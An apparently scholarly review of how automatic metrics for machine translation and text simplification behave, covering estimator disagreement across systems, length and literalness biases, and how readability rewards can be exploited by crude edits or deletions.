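Marmonier and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that TER remains meaningful for every system, because the editors saw all nine candidates together and borrowed from those they had not selected. Borrowing does bring the reference closer to the other candidates, but it doesn't remove the advantage of the starting point. If two translations are equally good and differ only in synonyms, the one the editor started from will need fewer edits.

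The editors' choices are still evidence of translation quality. The two editors researched the terminology and accepted DeepSeek-R1's version unchanged about five times as often as any other system's, even though the order on screen favoured the translations CometKiwi scored highest. But they could see the system names, and Marmonier and colleagues report being consistently impressed by DeepSeek-R1's knowledge of obscure terms. An editor who expects one system to be right may accept its output more readily. Hiding the names, or scoring all nine systems against a translation written from scratch, would have shown how much of the lead was due to better translation.

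### Lower agreement on the strongest system

Besides comparing whole systems by average rank, Marmonier and colleagues asked how well the quality estimators identify the better and worse translations within each system's output. The tau between CometKiwi and COMET was 0.53 for OPUS-MT, one of the weakest systems, but 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. If ties are ignored, the two metrics order about 77% of translation pairs the same way for OPUS-MT and 67% for DeepSeek-R1.

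The averages for the two kinds of system differ less:

| Comparison | Dedicated translation models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi with COMET | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| MetricX-24 with TER | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Both differences are statistically significant. Marmonier and colleagues attribute them to current estimators being better suited to the output of dedicated translation models than to that of general-purpose language models. They rule out the amount of context as the cause, because the segment-by-segment version of Llama 4 behaved like the versions that translated whole documents. They suspect that agreement was weak on DeepSeek-R1 because the estimators lack the factual knowledge to judge specialised terms. The editors had noticed that CometKiwi was insensitive to terminology and sometimes rewarded trivial details, such as the type of apostrophe or hyphen.

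The evidence that system type matters is weak, because the language-model group consists of four versions of Llama 4 plus DeepSeek-R1. If the group figure is a simple average, the Llama 4 versions alone average about 0.46, so excluding DeepSeek-R1 closes nearly half of the gap to the dedicated models.

A narrower range of quality could produce the same pattern, since it lowers correlations here as it does after selection. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports an example from translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. For one text, expert scores averaged 95.2 with a standard deviation of 4.8, and no automatic metric correlated significantly with them. For another, the standard deviation was 26.2, and BERTScore, which compares the word vectors of an output and its reference, reached a correlation of 0.85. Similarly, *Tangled up in BLEU*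 (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that a few outlying systems can make a metric look much more reliable than it is.

The confidence intervals in the French study imply that COMET scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.08 for OPUS-MT. If the scores are normally distributed and CometKiwi tracks COMET with the same amount of random error for both systems, the narrower spread alone would lower tau from 0.53 to about 0.39. The same calculation for the two groups gives a drop from 0.49 to about 0.45. By this rough estimate, a narrower range accounts for roughly two-thirds of each gap. The rest may reflect a real weakness on language-model output, or these assumptions may be wrong.

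A narrow range is still a practical problem for anyone using the metric on good translations. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) found that metrics struggle to separate translations of the same source, especially when all of them are good. The remedy depends on the cause. If estimators misjudge the style of language models, training them on more language-model output should help. If the translations are merely close in quality, a developer needs a more precise metric or harder test sentences.

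Part of the remaining agreement may reflect only how hard each source is to translate. In the data of Proietti and colleagues, XCOMET reached a tau of 0.221 with human ratings when given the source and the translation, not far above the 0.182 of a Sentinel model given only the source. CometKiwi's tau of 0.33 with COMET on DeepSeek-R1's output also falls within the range that the Sentinel models achieved in the French study from the source alone.

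### Checks against human ratings

The French study covers one language pair, in one direction, and one kind of text. Marmonier and colleagues also point out that COMET and TER are only proxies. When CometKiwi and COMET disagree on DeepSeek-R1's translations, we cannot tell which is wrong without separate human ratings, which the study did not collect.

Such ratings exist for other languages. In *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) tested whether the same metric score corresponds to the same human rating for every system. They used MQM ratings from the 2023 WMT campaign, written here as negative numbers so that higher is better. In Chinese–English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the system that people rated best and −10.2 for the one they rated worst, NLLB with greedy decoding.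 XCOMET ranked that NLLB system 12th instead of 15th. It also overrated NLLB in the other two language pairs and, by the paper's measure, underrated GPT-4 in all three.

These results resemble the French ones, in which CometKiwi favoured NLLB-3.3B over DeepSeek-R1. XCOMET seems to favour NLLB too, but the evidence that it disfavours a strong language model is weak. Any noisy metric will tend to underrate the best systems and overrate the worst on this measure, because the measure predicts human ratings from metric scores and such predictions shrink towards the average. Changes in rank are better evidence, since each system's average covers between 557 and 1,976 segments, depending on the language pair, and random errors largely cancel. NLLB gained ranks in all three pairs. GPT-4 lost little, as both XCOMET and people placed it first or second every time.

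In the 2025 WMT evaluation, Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced the human ranking of systems for 14 language pairs, giving more weight to statistically clear differences. CometKiwi scored 0.526. A Sentinel model that received only the source, and so could not tell the systems apart, scored 0.509. Lavie and colleagues repeated the analysis on a subset consisting mainly of general-purpose language models and public translation services, leaving out systems that developers might have tuned on metrics. CometKiwi's score rose slightly, to 0.551, whereas one would expect a fall if CometKiwi were generally worse at judging language models.

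The WMT figures do not contradict the French result, because ranking systems and ranking one system's sentences are different tasks. The 2025 texts were also unusually hard for CometKiwi, because the organisers chose long, difficult passages and included languages, such as Bhojpuri, for which systems sometimes produced the wrong language. Both studies found that CometKiwi can rank systems poorly even when nobody has tuned them on it. Its agreement with COMET also varies so much between systems that a single correlation measured on a weak system cannot predict how CometKiwi will behave when choosing among a strong system's outputs.

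## How length and literal structure bear on quality scores

In the French study, translations of longer sentences tended to have lower COMET scores, but the correlations could not show whether the metric penalises length itself. Testing that requires translations that differ in form but not in quality, and Zhang and colleagues built such translations for length. The evidence on sentence structure is less direct and comes mostly from a study of how literal human and machine translations are.

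### Length with quality held fixed

Zhang and colleagues define length bias as the average score that an estimator gives to translations of length l, minus their true quality θ:

Bias(l) = E[score | length l] − θ

If every translation in a comparison has the same true quality θ, any systematic change in the score with length is bias, and we can identify it without knowing the value of θ.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the effect of lengthening the text, using WMT24++, a collection of English texts with post-edited professional translations into more than 50 languages. For ten of these languages, they took the first five segments of each document, with each segment one or two sentences long. They built five passages from these segments, starting with the first alone and adding one at a time. They treat the post-edited translations as free of errors, so an unbiased score should stay level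 as the passage grows.

The second test compares two translations of the same source. A language model rephrased each reference translation five times, and Zhang and colleagues kept the two versions with the best reference-based MetricX scores if those scores differed by 0.1 to 1 point. Two professional annotators then assessed each pair without knowing which version the researchers had counted as shorter. Of 1,851 pairs, the researchers kept the 1,759 in which both annotators considered the two versions equally good.

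Each of the two tests covers six estimators, four of which appear in both. All but one of the language-model judges use a prompt with a few examples.

| Estimator | Score change from one segment to five (100-point scale) | Shorter version scored higher, from English | Shorter version scored higher, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | −4.0 to −8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | −1.5 to −5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
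| XCOMET-XL | not tested | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | −2.5 to −9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B judge | −5.4 to −13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 judge, fine-tuned | −1.7 to −5.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro judge | −1.8 to −8.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judge | not tested | 40.6% | 42.2% |

In the first test, every estimator scored the longest passages lower on average than the shortest in all ten languages. On this scale, MQM deducts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one. The drop in MetricX-24's score is therefore equivalent to one or two minor errors in total across the four added segments.

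The assumption that the translations contain no errors is the weak point, because many human references in the 2024 WMT campaigns contained errors. Post-editing should have removed many such errors, but one real minor error in every four segments would explain the smallest of MetricX-24's drops, though not a drop of 13.5 points.

The second test avoids this problem because human annotators compared the two versions directly, and its effects are smaller. MetricX-24 scored the shorter version higher in 54.2% of the 1,759 pairs, CometKiwi in 55.3% and XCOMET in 53.2%. Chance alone would typically move these figures about 1.2 points from 50%, so the preferences are probably real. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead scored the longer version higher in 58.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. The two small open-weight judges showed almost no preference, but they returned usable scores for only 731 and 940 pairs.

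The averages combine results that differ greatly between languages and between pairs. When the translations were in English, CometKiwi scored the shorter one higher in 53% of the pairs whose lengths differed by up to 20 tokens. Pooling the published counts by length difference gives 69% for 20–40 tokens, 71% for 40–60 and 86% for more than 60, though the last group has only 28 pairs. Translations out of English show no such trend. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between the bias and how much a text normally expands or contracts in a given language.

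### Consequences for selection

Zhang and colleagues tested only pairs, not the large pools that reranking uses. The best-of-n formula gives a rough estimate for those pools. If length and score are jointly normal among equally good candidates, a 54.2% preference for the shorter one corresponds to a correlation of about −0.13. Multiplying this by 2.6, the factor for 128 candidates, implies that the best candidate under MetricX-24 would be about a third of a standard deviation shorter than average. For CometKiwi with English output, the same calculation gives about 0.8 standard deviations. Real candidates also differ in quality, which would reduce the influence of length.

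Choosing the shorter of two equally good translations does not harm that sentence. Favouring shorter translations is harmful when it leads to choosing a slightly worse one, or when the estimator is also used to measure progress and part of the reported gain comes from brevity.

XCOMET and MetricX-24 both tend to score shorter translations higher, so using XCOMET as a second metric would make part of a false gain on MetricX-24 look real. Gemini 2.5 Flash tends to score longer translations higher, so it might understate a real gain if the selected translations were also shorter.

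The bias in the first test affects filtering, because filtering applies one threshold to different sources. A developer who uses the same threshold for single sentences and long passages will discard more of the long passages, even when the translations are equally good.

### Correcting the length penalty

Zhang and colleagues attribute MetricX-24's penalty on longer passages to its training data. In blocks of text with human MQM ratings, the share of perfect translations falls as the blocks get longer, so a model trained on such data can learn to predict errors from length itself. The penalty persists in larger models. For translations out of English, the shorter version won 51.6% of the time with the smallest MetricX-24 model and 54.7% with the largest.

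To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues retrained the estimator to predict error density, the number of error points divided by the segment's length, and then multiplied the prediction by the length to recover an ordinary score. This reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments but did not remove it. The multiplication may explain the remaining penalty, because even a small density predicted for a clean text produces a larger deduction when the text is longer.

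Retraining changed agreement with human raters only slightly. The share of translation pairs that the metric ranked in the same order as the raters rose from 58.8% to 58.9% on single sentences and fell from 74.5% to 73.1% on blocks of up to 2,000 tokens. Giving MetricX-24 a reference also weakens the penalty, probably because the reference shows how long a good translation should be, but does not remove the penalty. Zhang and colleagues report results for both corrections on the growing passages but not on the pairs of equally good translations, so the corrections' effect on reranking is unknown.

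### Measuring literalness

Sentence structure is harder to vary on its own than length, because changing it usually changes the wording and often the meaning. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) takes an observational approach. It tests a hypothesis from translation studies that translations become less literal as translators draft and revise them. The study uses several measures of how closely a translation h follows its source s, and four of them concern structure.

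*Part-of-speech similarity* compares the sequences of word classes, P(s) and P(h), using the longest series of tags that occurs in both in the same order (LCS):

PosSim = 2 · |LCS(P(s), P(h))| / (|P(s)| + |P(h)|)

*Dependency-relation overlap* compares the sets of relations R(s) and R(h), such as "verb with a pronoun as its subject". It divides the number of relations the two sentences share by the number that occur in either:

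TreeSim = |R(s) ∩ R(h)| / |R(s) ∪ R(h)|

The other two start from a word alignment A, a set of links between corresponding words. *Alignment density* is the number of links relative to the longer sentence:

Density = |A| / max(|s|, |h|)

*Crossings* counts the pairs of links that cross when one sentence is written above the other, so it rises as their word orders diverge.

"Jetzt liest sie ein Buch" is a normal German translation of "Now she reads a book", with the verb before the subject as German grammar requires. Another version, "Sie liest gerade", means only "She is reading at the moment".

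| Measure | "Jetzt liest sie ein Buch" | "Sie liest gerade" |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech similarity | 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8 | 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5 |
| Relation overlap | 4 / 4 = 1 | 2 / 4 = 0.5 |
| Alignment density | 5 / 5 = 1 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |
| Crossings | 1 | 2 |

The second version is less literal on all four measures, but this is partly because it leaves out the book. The measures cannot distinguish a free translation from an incomplete one. Marmonier and colleagues therefore calculated literalness only for translations with a MetricX-24 error score of 5 or less, on a scale of 0 to 25.

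Marmonier and colleagues validated the measures on English idioms with a literal and an idiomatic translation into nine languages. Relation overlap was higher for the literal version in 75% of cases, and part-of-speech similarity in 73%. The crossings measure did worst, giving the expected result only 20% of the time for Japanese, whose word order differs greatly from that of English. They dropped that measure and combined the other three structural measures with three based on the similarity of sentence or word vectors. The resulting index runs from 0 to 1, where higher means more literal.

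The index is only partly a measure of syntax. Part-of-speech similarity and relation overlap together make up about a quarter of the total weight, and they have zero weight for nine languages without a reliable parser. Similarity in meaning between the whole source and the whole translation has the largest weight. It also correlated best with human judgements of literalness on 436 English–French pairs, at 0.59, compared with 0.28 for part-of-speech similarity and 0.25 for relation overlap. But similarity in meaning also falls when a translation is inaccurate, so the index may partly measure translation quality.

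### Human and machine translations compared

Marmonier and colleagues applied the index to 960 English segments in 54 target languages and regional varieties. They compared the first human translations with the output of six language models and two NLLB translation models. The next table gives the main results, with the language models in the mode that lets them reason before answering:

| Translation | Literalness | MetricX-24 error (lower is better) |
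|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 0.582 | 3.02 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.594 | 3.32 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.603 | 4.74 |
| OLMo-32B | 0.603 | 10.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.611 | 6.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.617 | 8.14 |
| NLLB-3.3B, beam search | 0.615 | 6.87 |
| NLLB-3.3B, random sampling | 0.583 | 13.27 |

Human translators were the least literal, and Gemma4-31B came closest to them among the language models. However, the human translations have an advantage on MetricX-24 because the references are edited versions of them.

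The two NLLB rows come from the same model, decoded with beam search and with random sampling. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step, while random sampling draws each word according to the model's probabilities. Sampling lowered literalness almost to the human level but nearly doubled the error score, so low literalness does not by itself indicate quality. Only 7,325 of the 51,840 sampled translations were good enough for the literalness calculation, compared with 23,098 from beam search.

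### Literalness and MetricX-24 across revisions

In another part of the study, each language model produced two to five translations of a segment, each meant to improve on the one before. The instructions didn't mention literalness. No metric was used to select the translations or to train the models to revise them, so the results are evidence about how two measures move together, not about what happens when a system is optimised against one.

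Average literalness fell with every revision for all six models. For Qwen3-32B it went from 0.610 in the first draft to 0.569 in the fifth, and for Gemma4-E4B from 0.609 to 0.535. Gemma4-31B ended at 0.525, well below the human figure. The MetricX-24 error scores, calculated with the human references, followed no common pattern:

| Draft | Translations, all models | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma4-E4B | Gemma4-31B | OLMo-32B | OLMo-32B-SFT |
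|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283,021 | 7.73 | 6.08 | 4.91 | 3.50 | 9.31 | 8.46 |
| 2 | 280,259 | 7.70 | 6.15 | 4.72 | 3.35 | 8.67 | 8.09 |
| 3 | 235,093 | 7.78 | 5.77 | 4.92 | 3.49 | 8.79 | 7.87 |
| 4 | 108,470 | 6.69 | 5.55 | 5.25 | 3.76 | 9.27 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 65,277 | 4.73 | 4.88 | 5.12 | 4.10 | 9.71 | 7.42 |

As drafts became less literal, Qwen3-8B's score improved from 7.73 to 4.73 (lower is better), while Gemma4-31B's worsened from 3.50 to 4.10. One possible reading is that revision helps a weak model by freeing it from the source's wording, but leads a strong model away from a translation that was already good.

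That reading is unreliable because fewer than a quarter as many translations reached the fifth draft as the first. The Qwen and Gemma models averaged about three drafts per segment, so their averages for the last drafts probably come from a small and unusual selection. The mix of languages alone could produce changes of this size. In single translations, Qwen3-8B's error score ranged from under 3 for Mandarin and German to about 20 for Swahili. If it wrote five drafts more often for languages it handles well, its fifth-draft average would improve even if revision had no benefit.

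The first two drafts offer a fairer comparison because they cover nearly the same number of translations. Between them, literalness fell for every model and the MetricX-24 score improved for five of the six, though by only 0.03 for Qwen3-8B. In the study's separate results for French, Qwen3-8B's literalness fell with every draft, from 0.652 to 0.602, so a changing mix of languages cannot fully explain the decline. Following the same segments through all their drafts would show how much of the later divergence is real.

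The literalness figures also exclude translations with an error score above 5, while the MetricX-24 averages include them. The references are human translations, which tend to be freer, so MetricX-24 may give some credit for moving away from the source that a quality estimator without a reference would not.

### Estimators and figurative language

Idioms directly test how estimators without a reference respond to literalness. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested eleven trained quality estimators and ten language models acting as judges on pairs of literal and idiomatic translations. For the source sentence "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly," the literal French version keeps the flying pigs, while the idiomatic one uses the equivalent French expression, "quand les poules auront des dents" ("when hens have teeth").

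Most of the systems gave the literal translations higher scores on average. Only the two larger MetricX-24 models and Gemma4-31B consistently scored the idiomatic ones higher. The test set also includes three-sentence passages in which none, one, two or all of the idioms are translated literally, and only Gemma4-31B reliably ranked these in the right order. Newer training data and larger models somewhat reduced the bias towards literal translations, but size did not reduce MetricX-24's length bias.

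These sentences are an extreme case because Marmonier and colleagues chose idioms whose literal translation differs from the established equivalent, so the literal version is nearly always wrong. In ordinary prose, a close translation may be good. The result still shows that many estimators, used for reranking, would tend to choose the wrong candidate from a pool containing both versions.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares human and machine translations of the same literary passages. Readers tended to prefer the human translations, but CometKiwi gave the machine versions a higher average score (0.760 against 0.722), and MetricX-QE also scored them better. Kendall's tau between the estimators' scores and the readers' judgements was between −0.08 and −0.32. The estimators may favour literal translations, and human translators are generally less literal, but the comparison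 does not separate literalness from other differences in style.

Language models showed a related tendency as editors. When they post-edited the human translations in WMT24++, they were slightly more likely to alter the freer ones (correlations between −0.07 and −0.11), while human editors were slightly more likely to alter the literal ones (0.03). These correlations are very weak, and the models rewrote at least 87% of the translations anyway.

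### The missing measurements of metric-optimised output

No published study appears to have measured tree depth, dependency length, literalness or lexical diversity in translations chosen by QE reranking or produced by a model trained on a quality estimator's score. The closest experiments use reference-based metrics and look at vocabulary.

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) is an early study that used BLEURT for MBR decoding. The chosen translations were less probable under the translation model and worded differently from those of beam search. The different wording could have made the sentences either simpler or more complex.

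Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained an English–Dutch model on novels and then used reinforcement learning with various rewards, including COMET and a classifier trained to tell original Dutch from human translations into Dutch. They measured lexical diversity in several ways, including the type–token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) and MTLD (the average length of a stretch of text that keeps this ratio above a threshold). Higher values mean a more varied vocabulary.

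| Version | COMET | MetricX-24 error | Type–token ratio | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | – | 0.153 | 96.0 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 2.66 | 0.150 | 90.4 |
| COMET reward | 81.9 | 2.64 | 0.147 | 90.9 |
| Classifier reward | 81.0 | 2.75 | 0.137 | 26.8 |
| Both rewards | 80.4 | 2.83 | 0.145 | 91.0 |

With COMET as the only reward, diversity hardly changed. But COMET fell slightly on the test novels, so this result does not show how raising COMET affects diversity. With the classifier as the only reward, MTLD fell to less than a third of its original value, and adding COMET to the reward prevented this.

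The training also included a term that kept the model close to its original data. Lai and colleagues trained another version without that term, using COMET and a different classifier as rewards. Whether its output was more or less diverse than that of the model before reinforcement learning depended on the measure. Its type–token ratio was well below the earlier model's, at 0.121 against 0.150, but its MTLD was slightly higher, at 92.4 against 90.4.

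A researcher could measure how QE reranking affects syntax with existing tools, by parsing every candidate in a pool and comparing the chosen translation with a random one from the same pool. Comparing it with greedy or beam-search output would confuse the estimator's effect with that of sampling, which alone lowered NLLB's literalness by about 0.03. Based on the length results, learned estimators should choose somewhat shorter translations, which usually have shallower trees. Based on the idiom results, they should choose more literal translations of figurative language. These predictions would conflict for English sentences with deep trees, because a literal translation keeps the nesting that a shorter one might lose.

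## Text simplification when readability is the target

Text simplification often aims for shorter sentences and shallower parse trees, which in translation are at most side effects of optimising for quality. A simplification system rewrites a text in the same language, keeping its meaning, so that it can be understood by more people, such as language learners or people with aphasia. Developers may therefore use a structural measure as the target and rely on other scores to check that the text is still accurate and well formed.

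### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

The best-known target of this kind is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Take the sentence "The committee postponed the vote because some members had not received the report, and the chairman promised to send copies before the next meeting." It has 24 words and 36 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 11.47. Three edits lower it:

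| Version | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 1.50 | 11.47 |
| New sentence in place of "and" | 11.5 | 1.52 | 6.85 |
| Full stop after "received the" | 12 | 1.50 | 6.79 |
| Everything after "vote" deleted | 5 | 1.60 | 5.24 |

Putting a full stop after "received the" leaves two fragments but gives a slightly lower grade than the sensible split. Removing the short word "and" raises the average number of syllables per word, which increases the grade more than the shorter sentences reduce it. The version with the lowest grade has lost most of the information.

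*Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric* (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021) traces the formula to Rudolf Flesch's 1948 version, which he based on reading tests for children in grades 3 to 7. In 1975, Kincaid and colleagues refitted the weights using 531 Navy personnel and 18 passages from training manuals. People had written all of these passages, mostly without errors. In such text, short sentences tend to go with simple content, but a program can shorten sentences without simplifying anything. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which intervening on the proxy breaks its relation to the goal.

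### Lowering the grade without simplifying

Tanprasert and Kauchak tested how easily a system could exploit the formula. They took the output of five simplification systems on sentences from Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors have rewritten at several reading levels. They then applied six crude edits to between 10% and 100% of the sentences:

- inserting a full stop at random
- inserting "the" at random
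- replacing the longest word with "the"
- replacing a random word with a full stop
- replacing a random word with "the"
- inserting a random full stop and also replacing the longest word with "the"

They repeated each experiment 100 times and also computed BLEU and SARI. SARI, short for "system output against references and against the input sentence", is the usual metric for simplification. It measures how closely the system's choices of which words and short word sequences to add, keep and delete match those in human simplifications, and averages the three results. Researchers developed it because BLEU can penalise good simplifications. *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) reports that earlier work found a negative correlation between BLEU and simplicity.

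The results for Dress-Ls, which had the best BLEU and SARI of the five systems, were as follows (BLEU and SARI on a scale of 0 to 100):

| Edit | Sentences edited | Grade | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.02 | 23.7 | 36.3 |
| Random full stop | 10% | 4.54 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| Random full stop | 100% | 1.42 | 19.5 | 36.1 |
| Longest word replaced with "the" | 100% | 3.62 | 20.5 | 36.2 |
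| Full stop and replacement | 100% | 0.16 | 17.1 | 36.0 |

Before any edits, a system called Hybrid had the lowest grade, 4.78. Adding random full stops to only a tenth of Dress-Ls's sentences would give it the lowest grade, and it would still lead on BLEU and SARI. Inserting "the" into every sentence instead raised the grade to 5.19 because it made the sentences longer.

The software may have exaggerated the largest drops. Applying the formula by hand to Dress-Ls's average of 14.4 words per sentence, with one full stop added to each sentence, gives a grade of about 2.4 instead of 1.42, which is still a large drop for an edit that only damages the text.

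SARI hardly moved because it mostly reflected deletions, and a misplaced full stop has almost no effect on which source words are missing. Dress-Ls scored 97 to 99 out of 100 for deletions, compared with 2 to 4 for additions and 5 to 12 for words kept, so deletions supplied about nine-tenths of its SARI score. Inserting "the" raised the score for single-word additions from 3.8 to 5.2, because the human simplification often contains that word. BLEU fell further than SARI because one misplaced token breaks up every longer sequence that spans it. A developer who checked the grade against SARI would therefore miss these edits. BLEU would detect some of them, but it can also penalise legitimate sentence splits.

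Real systems can shorten sentences by deleting content. Hybrid split no sentences but averaged 12.4 words per sentence, compared with 23.1 in the source and 12.7 in the human simplifications. Tanprasert and Kauchak infer that it relied on deletion, which may explain why its BLEU score was only 10.8. They recommend that researchers evaluate systems by reporting the grade's components and the share of sentences split, instead of the grade itself. The grade is still in use. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) reports it alongside SARI, BLEU and BERTScore, but acknowledges that it covers only surface features.

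### Judging simplifications without a reference

Human raters usually judge whether a simplification is grammatical, preserves the meaning and is simpler than the source. A score that correlates positively with one of these qualities can correlate negatively with another. Martin, Bordes and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-less Quality Estimation of Text Simplification Systems*, compared about 60 measures on data from QATS, a 2016 competition in which annotators had labelled 631 simplifications as good, OK or bad on each quality. On the 126 test pairs, BLEU between the output and its source correlated at 0.53 with meaning preservation and 0.34 with grammaticality, but at −0.27 with simplicity. A system can maximise this BLEU score by leaving the source unchanged.

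Length was the best predictor of simplicity. On the 505 training pairs, syllables per sentence correlated with the simplicity labels at −0.52, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade at only −0.36. The formula is probably too sensitive to individual words in a short text, because one extra syllable in a ten-word sentence raises the grade by 1.18.

Selecting for short output would also favour simplifications that leave out information. One system reduced a long sentence about the arrest of the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladic to its opening clause, which says only that he had evaded capture for years. Annotators labelled the result good for grammar, OK for simplicity and bad for meaning. The number of words in the source alone correlated with the simplicity labels at −0.38, so some of length's correlation with simplicity came from differences between the sources. That part does not help to choose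 between two simplifications of the same sentence.

An estimator trained on human ratings can combine evidence about all three aspects. Kriz, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Simple-QE*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict ratings from the source and the output. They used 1,200 outputs, from six systems on 200 Newsela sentences, and found these correlations with human ratings:

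| Score | Fluency | Meaning preservation | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| SARI | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Simple-QE | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Simple-QE with parse height | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Simple-QE with sentence length | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Simple-QE agreed with human ratings much better than BLEU and SARI did, though its agreement was weakest for simplicity. Adding parse height or sentence length as an explicit input did not help, and Kriz and colleagues suggest that BERT already picks up such features from the text. They propose using Simple-QE to optimise simplification systems. However, they trained and tested it on outputs from the same six systems, so its accuracy on a system optimised against it is unknown.

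Structural measures do much better on text written by people. Kriz and colleagues also tried to predict the reading level of human-written Newsela articles. Average sentence length correlated with the level of whole articles at 0.91, and parse height at 0.80. For single sentences, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.34. The high correlation between sentence length and the level of whole articles comes from Newsela's editors shortening sentences as part of a broader effort to simplify, so it does not show that sentence length would be an excellent target.

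Readability measures can correlate very weakly with human judgements of simplicity on system output. Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021), in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*, collected ratings for 600 outputs from six systems. Fifteen crowdworkers rated each output from 0 to 100 for how strongly they agreed that it was easier to understand than the original. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, computed 1,066 linguistic features and eight readability formulas on the same outputs. The highest correlation with the simplicity ratings was 0.215, for the change in the use of conjunctions. None of the eight formulas was among the ten best predictors, so their correlations were below about 0.16.

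Noise in the ratings cannot fully explain such low values, because one worker's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the average of the others. The more words a system removed, the lower its rating for meaning preservation tended to be (a correlation of −0.39), so in these data a shorter output was better evidence of lost meaning than of greater simplicity.

Alva-Manchego and colleagues found that automatic metrics scored poor simplifications more reliably than good ones, and that most metrics worked best on neural sequence-to-sequence systems. Using more human references did not significantly improve the correlations. They recommend first using BERTScore to check that the output is of high quality, and only then measuring the gain in simplicity with SARI or with SAMSA, a metric for sentence splitting. Successful optimisation makes the reliability problem worse, because it moves outputs into the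 quality range where the metrics are least able to distinguish between them.

### How much structure changes in real simplification

Before using a structural measure as a target, a developer needs to know how far it falls when people simplify a text. In the German sentence pairs of Wang and colleagues, tree depth and mean dependency length were only 4–5% lower in the simplified versions, the composite score was about 2% lower, and the share of long links stayed the same. They acknowledge that some of the simplifications may replace difficult words without altering the structure. All four measures fell in six pairs that they chose because the simplified sentence clearly had a simpler structure, but selecting the pairs this way makes the result weak evidence for the measures.

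A system that cut tree depth by 30% on similar German sentences would be reducing it far more than the human simplifiers did, perhaps by dropping clauses. But the normal amount of change depends on the material. In the Newsela data, the human simplifications had about 45% fewer words per sentence than the originals.

### Training on readability

Training a system on another metric can affect readability too. Dress-Ls is the product of reinforcement learning with a reward that included SARI. Another of the five systems, EncDecA, is a basic neural model without reinforcement learning:

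| System | SARI | BLEU | Words per sentence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncDecA | 36.0 | 21.2 | 17.0 | 5.76 |
| Dress-Ls | 36.3 | 23.7 | 14.4 | 5.02 |

Dress-Ls scores better on all four measures, and its sentence length is closer to the human average of 12.7. The proxies agree, perhaps because the training led to some real simplification. The comparison cannot establish this without human ratings, and the two systems may differ in other ways.

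When readability is the reward, developers have to decide how readable the text should be. *Keep it Simple* (2021) at first aimed to lower every paragraph by four grades, but made the target depend on the starting grade after its analysis of Newsela showed that human editors lower difficult paragraphs by more than easy ones. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier system that penalised any gap between the requested and predicted reading levels. Such targets remove the incentive to keep shortening sentences, but they still reward reaching the target by crude means. If the target for the committee sentence were grade 6.8, the fragments would get the same reward as the sensible split.

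Newer systems therefore add penalties or rewards for meaning. *RLDE* (2026) trains a model to edit documents step by step. Its reward gives readability a weight of 0.40, predictability under the language model GPT-2 a weight of 0.35, and grammar 0.25. It names the deletion of text to raise readability as a form of reward hacking, and it subtracts two penalties to discourage this:

meaning penalty = max(0, τ_sem − similarity between the new and previous versions)

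length penalty = max(0, τ_len − new length / previous length)

Each penalty is zero until the value falls below its threshold, τ. Both compare a draft with the previous version, not with the original, so small losses can accumulate. If τ_len were 0.8, five edits could each keep 80% of the text without any length penalty, and only 33% would remain. Comparing every draft with the original would penalise this cumulative loss. *RLDE* also uses human ratings of meaning preservation and coherence to assess whether the edits are real improvements.

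*Right at My Level* (2026) rewards simple vocabulary rather than simple sentence structure. The reward is the share of content words in the output at or below the learner's level, minus the same share in the source. If four of ten content words are too difficult, deleting them raises the share from 0.6 to 1.0 and gives the text the maximum possible reward, even if those words carried the main point. The system therefore has separate rewards for coherence and for preserving meaning. The meaning reward is based on entailment, which is whether one text follows from another. Because a shortened text usually follows from the original, an entailment test can detect omissions only if it checks whether the original follows from the shortened text.

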